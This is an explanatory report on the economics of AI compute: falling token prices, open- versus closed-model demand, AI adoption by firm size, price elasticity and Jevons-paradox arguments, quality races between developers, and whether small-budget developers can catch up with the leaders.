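Suppose the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens, and a user switches from asking for 1,000-token answers to giving an agent tasks that take a million tokens each. The user's cost per task rises from 1 cent to $1.

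Failed attempts can also make a model with a lower price per attempt cost more per success. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs 10 cents per success. A model that costs 8 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 9 cents per success. The first model also produces four failures for every success, and somebody has to spot them.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. They warn that if this continues, access to the most capable models may become concentrated among users with large budgets. Testing a model on a set of programming tasks can now cost thousands of dollars, which is difficult for small academic groups.

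The cost of a given score also fell unevenly, by about 31-fold a year for models with the highest science scores and 1.7-fold for those with the lowest, so someone who needs only a simple model should expect smaller savings. For programming, the study had only 13 best-value data points, and its estimate is compatible with anything from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. This is a serious gap in the evidence because programming is the largest use on OpenRouter.

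### Why buyers stay with closed models

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied the same marketplace from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue, at six times the price of open-weight models. The open-weight models in use scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on the science questions, and some scored higher than closed models that customers were paying for. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, scored 75% and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, but customers used it far more.

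To put a value on this, Nagle and Yue identified, for each week, the closed models that an open-weight model beat on both score and price. They calculated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if all users of those closed models had switched. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving comes to $24.8 billion for 2025, but the scaling is very rough because OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less.

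The calculation assumes that price and benchmark scores are all that matters, and Nagle and Yue list many reasons why they might not be:

- Benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability, safety and style.
- A company that has adapted its instructions and software to one model has to redo that work for another.
- A large, established seller can be held responsible when something goes wrong.
- Some buyers don't know that a cheaper model exists, or feel that nobody will blame them for choosing a famous supplier.
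- Others wrongly believe that using an open-weight model exposes their data, or that a model developed in China sends data there even when it runs on their own servers.

Their data can't show how much each reason matters. If the first two explain most of the $24.8 billion, that money is largely the price of things customers want. Better information could save customers much of it if the last two explain most of it.

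It often makes sense for a small firm to keep using its current model. A firm that pays $3 a month would save about $2 by switching to an open-weight model, which isn't worth an hour of anyone's time. A startup that spends $100,000 a month could save $70,000 and can afford to have an engineer compare models every few weeks. The largest savings from open-weight models therefore go to heavy users with technical staff, some of which are small companies.

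Nagle and Yue also estimated that without open-weight models, total spending would rise by only 1% to 3.5%. Users of those models would have to switch to the cheapest closed model of equal quality, but the increase would be small because developers of closed models sell small, cheap versions too. The estimate assumes that closed models' prices would stay the same, though they would probably be higher without competition from open-weight models.

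### Do low prices reach small firms?

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers every two weeks whether they have used AI. In November 2025 it broadened the question from the production of goods or services to any business function, so earlier figures are not comparable. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the results by firm size up to the release of October 22, 2026, averaging six surveys at a time:

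| Employees | Firms using AI |
| --- | --- |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |

Among firms with one to four employees, 20.8% used AI, according to an analysis of the Census data by the office company WeWork, reported by Poets&Quants for Undergrads. So the largest firms were about twice as likely to use AI as the smallest.

The gap in AI use between larger and smaller firms widened for a while. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Small firms appear to have increased their use since then. The share of all businesses using AI rose from 19.8% in early May to 24.6% in early October (the October figure is from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI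 use, every two weeks*). The great majority of US employers have fewer than 20 workers, so larger firms alone could not account for that increase.

Small firms would be less likely than large ones to use AI even if they were just as keen. If each worker independently had a 5% chance of bringing AI into the business, 19% of four-person firms would use it, as would nearly every firm with 250 workers. By that standard, the smallest firms are doing fairly well. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, a group of Census Bureau staff and academic economists, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Even among firms that used AI, 57% applied it to three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

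The survey records only whether a firm uses AI, so a shop that occasionally drafts an advertisement with it counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, though that was roughly 117,000 businesses during the study period.

Other sources show much higher use. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company, were paying for AI in September 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Neither figure is directly comparable with the Census results, because Ramp's customers are unlikely to be typical employers and the executives answered a different survey.

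Age may matter as well as size. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use among younger and more productive firms. In JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, 10% of the newest group, from 2025, had paid for AI within six months, while an older group took more than six years to reach that level. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because for much of those six years there was little AI for a small business to buy.

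### What else limits adoption

Few firms that don't plan to use AI cite cost as a reason. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the NC Department of Commerce, uses Census responses from businesses in the state. Of those with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 63% considered it not applicable to their work. Lack of knowledge and concerns about privacy or security came next, at about 22% each. Only 7% cited cost, and 6% cited a lack of skilled workers. A further fall in token prices would do little for most of these firms, although those that see no use for AI may never have checked what it would cost.

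Firms that want more than a chatbot face other expenses. They have to connect the model to their records, check its work, train staff and change how they do things. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that high upfront costs favor firms that can spread them over a large volume of work. Suppose it costs $50,000 to build a system that handles customer complaints, and inference costs 10 cents per complaint. The table shows the cost per complaint for two firms before and after the price of inference falls by 90%:

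| Complaints over the system's life | Inference at 10 cents | Inference at 1 cent | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $5.10 | $5.01 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | $0.15 | $0.06 | 60% |

Both firms pay the same price for tokens, but the larger one gains far more when that price falls. Cheaper inference can therefore widen the gap between large and small users when firms have to build their own systems.

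Staff and data add to this advantage. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, linked surveys of Danish firms to employee records. Larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI and related technologies, and firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt AI itself. These are correlations, so hiring a few engineers wouldn't necessarily make a small firm a successful user. Large firms also tend to have more of their own records to use in adapting and testing a model.

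Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis separate the cost of getting and using a technology from the cost of reorganizing work around it. In passages that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, they argue that the first cost has collapsed for AI, since a firm needs only an account and a few lines of code, while the second falls slowly. A hospital that adopts an AI diagnostic tool must still redesign its clinical routines, get regulatory approval, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

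A software company can build the complaints system once and sell it to thousands of businesses, so that each small firm pays only a small part of the $50,000. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that many startups are working on such products, but that they are still at an early stage outside a few industries.

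## Does cheaper compute lead to more spending on compute, and by whom?

Buyers use more compute when its price falls, but they spend more on it only if their use grows faster than the price drops. In most estimates for AI and cloud computing, use grows about as fast as the price drops, or more slowly, so spending stays roughly flat or falls. Cheaper electricity makes little difference because electricity is a small part of the price of compute. Spending has risen anyway, especially at the largest developers, which have used cheaper hardware to train bigger models.

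### The rebound from saving energy

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 1% price cut raises the quantity bought by 1.1% and total spending by about 0.1%. At 0.8, the same cut lowers spending by about 0.2%.

An efficiency gain makes computing cheaper, so it leads to extra use, which cancels part of the energy saving. This is the rebound effect. Suppose a new chip does the same work with 1% less energy and costs no more to buy:

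1. The electricity bill for a given amount of computing falls by 1%.
2. Electricity is 7% of the full cost, so the full cost falls by 0.07%.
3. If sellers pass on the whole saving and the elasticity is 1.1, buyers use 0.077% more computing.
4. The extra computing takes back 0.077 of the 1% saved, or about 8%.

For small changes, the general formula is:

*rebound = price elasticity × energy share*

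An operator who expected to save 100 kWh would still save about 92. Counting the savings on cooling and buildings, the relevant share of costs is somewhat higher than 7%, but even at 15% the rebound would be only 17%. At a 7% share, overall energy use would rise, which economists call backfire, only if the elasticity of demand exceeded 14.

Software that gives the same answer with 1% fewer operations saves 1% of the chip time, floor space and cooling as well as the electricity. The full cost falls by 1%, so the share in the formula is effectively one and the rebound equals the elasticity. Backfire then requires only an elasticity above one. At 1.1, the rebound is 110% and total energy use rises slightly.

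A lower electricity price leads to more use of computing, but it saves no energy in itself, so there are no savings for a rebound to offset. Halving the price would lower the full cost of a new US data center by 3.5%. At a price elasticity of demand of 1.1, its customers would use 4% more computing and spend 0.4% more on it.

When prices fall a long way, small differences in elasticity matter a great deal. If the elasticity is ε at every price, dividing the price by k multiplies use by k^ε and spending by k^(ε − 1). The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in the full price:

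| Elasticity | Use is multiplied by | Spending is multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.26 |
| 1.9 | 79 | 7.9 |

### What a Jevons paradox would require

In the 1860s, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. People who predict a Jevons paradox for AI usually mean that cheaper AI will increase use so much that total spending or energy consumption rises. This prediction concerns the full cost of compute, because customers respond to the price they pay, regardless of which of the seller's costs fell. Cheaper electricity alone could hardly increase use that much.

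Hull and Sattath (2026) show in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* how much the energy share matters in a different setting. The Bitcoin network pays a reward for solving puzzles that have no other use. They consider replacing these puzzles with calculations that customers want, such as the matrix multiplications in AI. The reward would then subsidize useful computing and lower its price. If electricity is the only cost and the reward is small compared with the market, total electricity use rises whenever the elasticity exceeds one.

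If electricity makes up a larger share of the cost of mining than of useful computing, the threshold is roughly the ratio of the two shares. In the paper's example, the shares are 80% and 40%, so the threshold is about two. With a 7% share for AI, the threshold would be more than 11, so the change would almost certainly reduce electricity use.

Better software could still cause backfire, as Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) expect in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centers grew by 550% but their electricity use grew by only 6%, so energy per computation fell by 84%. Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency could keep up because demand for earlier services, such as search and video streaming, slowed as markets matured. They see no such limit on demand for models that reason step by step, because these models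 give better answers the more they compute. They predict that even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would go into deeper reasoning and wider use.

The argument shows that there is always a way to use more compute, but not that anyone will pay for it. Each improvement takes much more computing than the last, and buyers stop when the next one isn't worth the price. Most already use models weaker than the best one. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on a combined benchmark index, while the best available model scored above 0.7.

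### How strongly buyers respond to price

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. They used 32,539 daily observations of price and usage, each for one model at one host. A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, but this is misleading because better models tend to be more expensive and more popular. Comparing only hosts of the same model gave 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also controls for each host's lasting advantages and each model's daily fluctuations, is 1.11 (95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 1.5).

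This figure probably overstates how far the whole market responds. When one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other hosts of the same model and would have bought tokens anyway. OpenRouter also chooses the host for customers who don't pick one, partly by price, so some of the response comes from its routing software. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but they leave open the possibility of one over several years, since firms take time to decide how to use AI.

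*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, found a somewhat weaker response. The prices of individual models barely changed between August 2025 and February 2026, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and estimated demand for each tier. The average elasticity was 0.78, assuming the whole market is twice as large as the usage on OpenRouter, but 1.10 if the market is only 1.5 times as large. Since nobody knows the right multiple, the thesis can't establish whether the elasticity is above or below one.

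*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, also describes demand as inelastic overall. Businesses with important tasks keep paying for expensive models because a few dollars of tokens can save an hour of a programmer's time. Hobbyists and automated software pipelines are far more sensitive to price, and some very cheap models were used for so many more tasks that total token use rose. Small users may therefore increase their use most when prices fall, even if large users account for most of the spending.

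Studies of ordinary cloud computing cover more years but are not specific to AI. Hull and Sattath collect three. One found an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, when the business was young. A 2026 study found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, the shares of a server that clouds rent out. The third found about 0.5 for customers choosing between regular machines and cheaper, interruptible ones.

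Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects the elasticity for AI to exceed one because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. That is plausible over several years, but most measured elasticities are lower. If the elasticity for the whole market is between 0.5 and 1.1, a tenfold price fall could cut total spending by as much as two-thirds or raise it by as much as a quarter.

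Actual use has grown much faster than one would predict from these figures. In Lisk's data, weekly usage tripled in six months, from 3.2 to 9.9 trillion tokens, although the listed prices of individual models hardly changed. New customers, new applications and better models must account for most of that growth. However, a better model at the same price is effectively a price cut, which an estimate based on listed prices leaves out.

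### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenAI's price cuts of summer 2026 show how buyers respond to much larger price changes. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, the mid-range model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On July 30, OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, with no change for Sol (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). OpenRouter customers paid half of OpenAI's list price for Terra and Luna from July 27 to August 14, so for most of that time Terra cost them 60% less and Luna 90% less than the original list prices.

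*GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an analysis by the marketplace OpenRouter, compares daily usage during the sale with daily usage from July 8 to July 26. Prices in the table are per million tokens generated, and the spending figures are calculated from price and usage.

| | Terra | Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price before the sale | $15.00 | $6.00 |
| July 27 to 29 | $7.50 | $3.00 |
| July 30 to August 14 | $6.00 | $0.60 |
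| After the sale | $12.00 | $1.20 |
| Daily usage during the sale | 5.6 times as high | 13.8 times as high |
| Daily spending during the sale | 2.2 to 2.3 times as high | 1.4 to 2.3 times as high |

The lower spending figures assume that all the usage came after the second price cut, and the higher figures assume that it was spread evenly over the 19 days. The implied elasticity is 1.9 to 2.0 for Terra and 1.1 to 1.4 for Luna.

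These elasticities are probably too high. All three models came out on July 9, so the comparison period includes a day before their release and the weeks when customers were just discovering them. Usage of Sol, which had no discount until August 17, rose by 11%.

They also include customers who switched from other models. Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, while the share of other companies' models fell by 5.3 percentage points. OpenRouter concludes that about three-quarters of the gain came from OpenAI's competitors, but market shares alone can't show that. If Terra and Luna had attracted only new demand and the use of every other model had stayed the same, the competitors' share would have fallen by 6.6 points, more than the actual 5.3.

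Separating new demand from switching requires an estimate of how much usage of other models would have grown without the sale. At the growth rate in Lisk's data, that usage would have risen by about 12% between the two periods. OpenRouter reports only that it rose gently. If it rose by 11%, only about an eighth of the additional Terra and Luna tokens came from other models, but if it rose by 5%, most of them did.

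The effect on total spending is unknown. A customer who switched from a model that costs $15 per million tokens to Luna at $0.60 spent 96% less on the same number of tokens, so their overall AI spending fell even though their spending on Luna rose.

Usage after the sale suggests that price was not the main influence on the largest customers. The price of both models doubled on August 15, yet daily usage over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. About a third of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried the models kept using them, but OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales". Much of the growth in spending therefore came from a small number of heavy users, although six days is too short to establish a trend.

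OpenAI attributed the price cuts to more efficient models and software and did not mention cheaper power. It reported that Sol had helped to rewrite low-level code and cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. A 20% saving can't account for an 80% price cut by itself. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

### When developers spend the savings on quality

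A developer that can train a model for less money may pass on the savings, keep them, or spend them on a better model. *Sunk costs and market structure* (Sutton, 1991) presents a theory of industries in which the last of these happens. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. In some industries, technology fixes the sunk cost of entry, because a new firm needs a plant of a certain size and gains nothing from a larger one. In others, firms can win customers by spending more in advance on research or advertising. The cost of competing then depends on what rivals spend, and economists call it an endogenous sunk cost.

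Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, derives the number of firms for the case in which technology fixes the entry cost. If customers spend a total of S and N equal firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each firm earns S/N² before paying the entry cost F. New firms enter as long as this covers F, so the number of firms is:

*N = √(S / F)*

If customers spend $40 billion and entry costs $10 billion, the market has room for two firms. A larger market or a lower entry cost makes room for more.

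The result changes when firms can spend money to improve quality. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) restates Sutton's model and shows that firms begin to raise their spending on quality once the market passes a certain size. If that spending grows enough, further market growth reduces the number of firms.

A simplified example with two AI developers shows why. Suppose customers pay $40 billion a year on top of the cost of running the models, and each developer's share of this revenue is proportional to its training compute raised to the power of 1.5. A developer with twice as much compute as its rival gets 74% of the revenue. In equilibrium, each developer spends $15 billion on training and keeps $5 billion. If one spent $12 billion or $18 billion while the other still spent $15 billion, it would keep only $4.7 billion.

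If the price of compute halved, each developer could train the same models as before for $7.5 billion and keep $12.5 billion. But if one of them spent $10 billion, it would win 61% of the revenue and keep $14.2 billion, leaving its rival with $8.3 billion. The rival would have to respond, and both would raise their budgets until each was spending $15 billion again, for twice as much compute. A third developer would still lose money at any budget.

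The table compares this race with a market where technology fixes the entry cost, so that a firm needs a certain amount of compute and gains nothing from more:

| Situation | Fixed amount of compute | Race for quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $10 billion to enter, two firms | $15 billion each, two firms |
| Compute at half price | $5 billion to enter, two firms | $15 billion each, two firms |
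| Compute at half price and twice the revenue | $5 billion to enter, four firms | $30 billion each, two firms |

The outcome depends on how strongly customers prefer the better model. If revenue were divided in proportion to compute, so that a developer with twice its rival's compute earned only 67% of their combined revenue, a third developer could enter at a profit. Cheaper compute would still not reduce what the first two spend.

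### Does AI fit Sutton's theory?

Customers pay more for better models, as the theory requires. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes in its calculation of a developer's profits that the price per token rises with model quality. Demirer and colleagues found that a model scoring ten points higher on their benchmark index costs almost 50% more. But benchmark scores alone explain only a tenth of the variation in prices, and much usage goes to mid-range models. In translation, where customers choose less capable models, they pay about 17 cents per million tokens sent, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization. A developer can therefore earn money without matching the leaders' training budgets.

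The structure of the market also fits the theory fairly well. The theory predicts that a market will have few leaders, but they can change from year to year. Korinek and Vipra (2024) attribute the market's concentration largely to the high fixed cost of developing a model. On OpenRouter in 2025, the largest developer had 25% to 50% of usage and the second-largest had 15% to 30%, with no clear trend over the year. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point.

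Similar patterns appear in older industries. Ellickson's *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* found that four to six supermarket companies made most of the sales in each of 51 regional US markets, however large the market was. Larger markets had more companies, but the additional ones ran low-quality stores. Symeonidis's *Price Competition and Market Structure* (1999) found that larger markets in UK manufacturing were less concentrated where entry costs were fixed, but that this did not hold in industries that spent heavily on research or advertising.

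The many developers of open-weight models form a similar fringe in AI. The comparison with supermarkets is imperfect, though, because open-weight models score nearly as high as closed ones on science questions.

Such concentration can still benefit customers. Ford and Stern measured customers' benefit by the ratio of quality to price. In their simulation, this ratio kept rising as the market grew, even after the number of firms began to fall and prices began to rise, because quality rose faster than prices. The measure leaves out other things customers may care about, such as their dependence on a few suppliers.

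### Training costs and data center spending

Leading training runs have become more expensive even as hardware has become cheaper. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of these runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, although a dollar bought about 38% more computing each year. An article by Epoch AI, listed by the website Price of Thinking, gives a slightly faster rate for the largest models, 2.8-fold a year, or a doubling every eight months.

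The cost of the final training run rose from about $40 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to $490 million for Grok 4, released in July 2025. That 2.9-fold annual increase is in line with both rates, though the comparison is rough because the models come from different companies.

Developers have spent more on compute, and each dollar has bought more of it. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, the compute used for leading models has grown 4.1-fold a year over the past 15 years. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of 3.0 is close to the growth in spending, and better use of the chips could explain the difference between the two.

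Cheaper electricity could have contributed very little to this growth. Energy makes up 9% of the cost of an average leading training run, so even free power would have let a developer buy only about 10% more compute with the same budget. Budgets grow 2.4-fold a year, which means they increase by 10% in less than six weeks.

Spending on data centers has followed the same course. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the price of computing power kept falling at its earlier rate, spending on those chips rose about 1.8-fold a year through 2025 and 2026. Recent increases in the price of memory and servers would make the rise steeper. Hyperscalers are among the main buyers, and Wiesner and colleagues list some of the plans announced in 2025:

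- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pledged to invest "hundreds of billions" of dollars in infrastructure for superintelligence.
- xAI, which is a developer rather than a hyperscaler, doubled its main cluster to 200,000 chips and raised about $20 billion for more data centers.
- OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

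Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, so one year of building at the pace Altman described would add about $440 billion to the industry's yearly costs. When OpenAI announced lower prices and more efficient models in July 2026, it said that meeting demand would also take more compute.

All this fits Sutton's theory, but it doesn't prove that cheaper compute caused the increase. Developers might have raised their budgets just as fast even if hardware prices had stayed constant, because they expected a much larger market for AI. In the two-firm example, too, budgets double because revenue grows, and the fall in the price of compute doesn't reduce them.

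### What happens if revenue doesn't follow

Developers can't keep raising their spending unless customers eventually pay for it. In the example, each developer's budget is a fixed fraction of what customers pay, so it would fall from $15 billion to $7.5 billion if revenue halved. If the cost of a leading training run grew 2.4-fold a year, it would rise from $490 million for Grok 4 in 2025 to $39 billion in 2030. If final runs still made up less than a quarter of a developer's spending on research and development compute, that spending would exceed $150 billion in 2030.

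Lower prices alone are unlikely to bring in that much revenue. With an elasticity near one, they leave total spending roughly unchanged, so the extra revenue has to come from new applications and from models good enough to do more valuable work. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. That 2.4-fold rise was twice as fast as the growth in training costs, but from a small base.

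If revenue stalls, both developers may for a while keep spending more than they can earn back, because the first to cut its budget risks losing customers to its rival. Investors could end the race sooner by refusing to fund it, but that alone wouldn't lower the cost of matching the leaders. If the leaders held their budgets at $15 billion, a newcomer would still need $15 billion to match their latest models, although matching last year's would cost less.

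## Can developers on small budgets catch up with the leaders?

A developer whose budget never grows can still train a better model every year, because chips and methods improve for everyone. The developer should eventually come close to the leaders on tasks with a maximum score, but can keep falling further behind on open-ended tasks. Cheaper electricity hardly affects either outcome. The best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best closed models on most recent measures, but nearly all of these open-weight models come from companies with large budgets.

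### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on compute:

*performance = f(investment)*

Chip prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. When chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Every developer, including the leaders, can also get more performance from a given budget, which they call the performance effect. The two effects always occur together because they result from the same improvement.

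The cost of training a model to a given accuracy can fall steeply. Training a model to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose the cost of any given capability falls tenfold each period. A large company spends $100 million on every model, a startup $1 million and an individual $10,000. One particular capability costs $1 billion at the start:

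| Period | Cost of the capability | Who can train it | What the large company's newest model would have cost at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | The large company | $1 billion |
| 3 | $1 million | The startup as well | $100 billion |
| 5 | $10,000 | The individual as well | $10 trillion |

By period 5, the individual can train a model that nobody could afford to train at the start, but the large company still has 10,000 times as much compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread, while the largest investors keep their lead and discover new capabilities first.

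Developers on small budgets can catch up when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost no room to improve and let everyone else catch up. Usefulness can also stop rising before accuracy does. An app that responds to a fixed set of voice commands doesn't get more useful when it learns to recognize rare words.

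Growing budgets, by contrast, widen the gap. If the large company in the example doubled its budget each period, its advantage over the individual would grow from 10,000-fold to 320,000-fold by period 5. Real budgets have grown quickly, partly because developers compete on quality. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase coming from the largest investors.

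### Why the gap widens and then narrows

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, calculate how these forces add up for language models. They measure performance by the loss, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so a lower loss is better. They use a formula from earlier research:

*loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)*

Here C is the number of operations in training. The 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent is small, so returns diminish sharply, and halving the rest of the loss takes almost 90 times as much compute.

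Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for 10^20 operations, which gives a loss of 2.55. One of them, the leader, raises its budget every year and the other never does. Three growth rates determine what happens next:

- Hardware improves, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year.
- Algorithms improve, so each operation is worth 2.8 times as much each year.
- The leader multiplies its investment by 3.57 each year.

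The developer on a fixed budget gets the first two, so its effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The leader gets all three and grows 14.0-fold. The difference between their losses after t years is:

*gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.0^(−0.155t))*

The table gives the result, along with how long ago the leader had as much effective compute as the other developer has now.

| Year | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Years behind the leader |
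| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 |

At first the leader's extra money buys large improvements, and the gap widens. Later the leader has little loss left to remove, while the other developer is still making easy progress. The gap peaks when the two are improving at the same speed. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time:

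*t = ln(ln 14.0 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years*

The starting budget drops out of this equation, so the leaders' advantage over a developer with a fixed budget peaks 3.3 years after that budget was last enough to match them. GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, cost about $25,000 to $50,000 to train, so the leaders' advantage over a developer still spending that much would have peaked around 2022. The date is sensitive to the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to nine or ten years.

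The result leaves out the time lag, which is in the last column of the table. By year 10, the fixed-budget developer's loss is only 0.09 higher than the leader's, but the developer is almost five years behind and its lag is still growing. Whether it has caught up depends on how much that 0.09 difference matters.

The leader's budget also can't grow at this rate for long. Gundlach and colleagues found that slowing or stopping this growth after five years hardly changes the gap in loss, because the leader's returns have diminished so much by then.

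They consider their data from real models inconclusive. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best one quickly approached the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap between small models and the best ones stayed constant or widened. The comparison by size is more relevant to developers on small budgets, because a model that is cheap to use can have been very expensive to train.

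Catching up is much easier for someone who only wants to run a model. In the paper's calculation, the size of model that a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year. Training compute rises with the square of model size, so this growth corresponds to an 81-fold yearly increase in training compute, compared with 14-fold for the leader. A later study by Gundlach's group found that costs fell fivefold a year for science questions, and even that rate would correspond to a 25-fold increase. Users on fixed budgets can therefore soon afford to run models close to the best, provided that somebody else trains them and makes them available.

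### What halving the electricity price adds

Halving the price of electricity lowers the full cost of computing by about 3.5%, so a dollar buys 3.6% more compute. At the rates above, improvements in hardware and algorithms together produce the same gain about every ten days, while halving the price of electricity produces it only once.

If power cost every developer half as much, each could buy 3.6% more compute, and the ratio between their amounts of compute wouldn't change. In the loss formula, that much extra compute removes about 0.55% of the loss above 1.7. The peak gap in loss between the leader and the developer on a small budget would shrink from 0.202 to 0.201, or widen to 0.203 if only the leader got the cheaper power, and both changes are negligible.

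### Measures with and without a ceiling

In July 2026, the authors of *Meek Models* and two colleagues revisited their conclusion. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether the gap would also close on measures other than loss. They consider any measure P(C) that rises smoothly with effective compute and never falls. The gap closes on that measure if

*P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0*

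as t grows, for any starting compute C₀ and any growth rates b > a > 1. Here b would be the leader's 14.0 and a the other developer's 3.92. They call measures that meet this condition "meek" and all others "mighty".

Their first theorem is that every measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, is meek. Both developers' scores keep rising toward the same limit, so the difference between them must eventually vanish.

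The second theorem covers measures without an upper limit. On these, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

*P(C) / log log C → 0*

The theorem also requires the measure's growth relative to log log C to settle into a steady rise or fall. The double logarithm arises because the first logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. After many years, the logarithm of the leader's compute is about 1.93 times that of the other developer's, because ln 14.0 / ln 3.92 = 1.93. The second logarithm turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, ln 1.93 = 0.66. So on a measure that grows exactly as fast as log log C, the gap neither closes nor keeps growing.

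Very few useful measures without a ceiling grow slowly enough to meet this condition. When compute (C) rises from 10^20 operations to 10^40, which is far more than anyone has used, log log C increases only from 3.8 to 4.5.

The same skill can be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, so she measures how often it is correct, which can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of failure, and the length of that task has no upper limit.

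Suppose a task has n steps and the model fails each step with probability ε, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The length at which it succeeds half the time is:

*n ≈ 0.69 / ε*

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a 69-step task half the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises success on the ten-step task modestly, to 99%, but the length of task the model completes half the time grows tenfold, to 693 steps.

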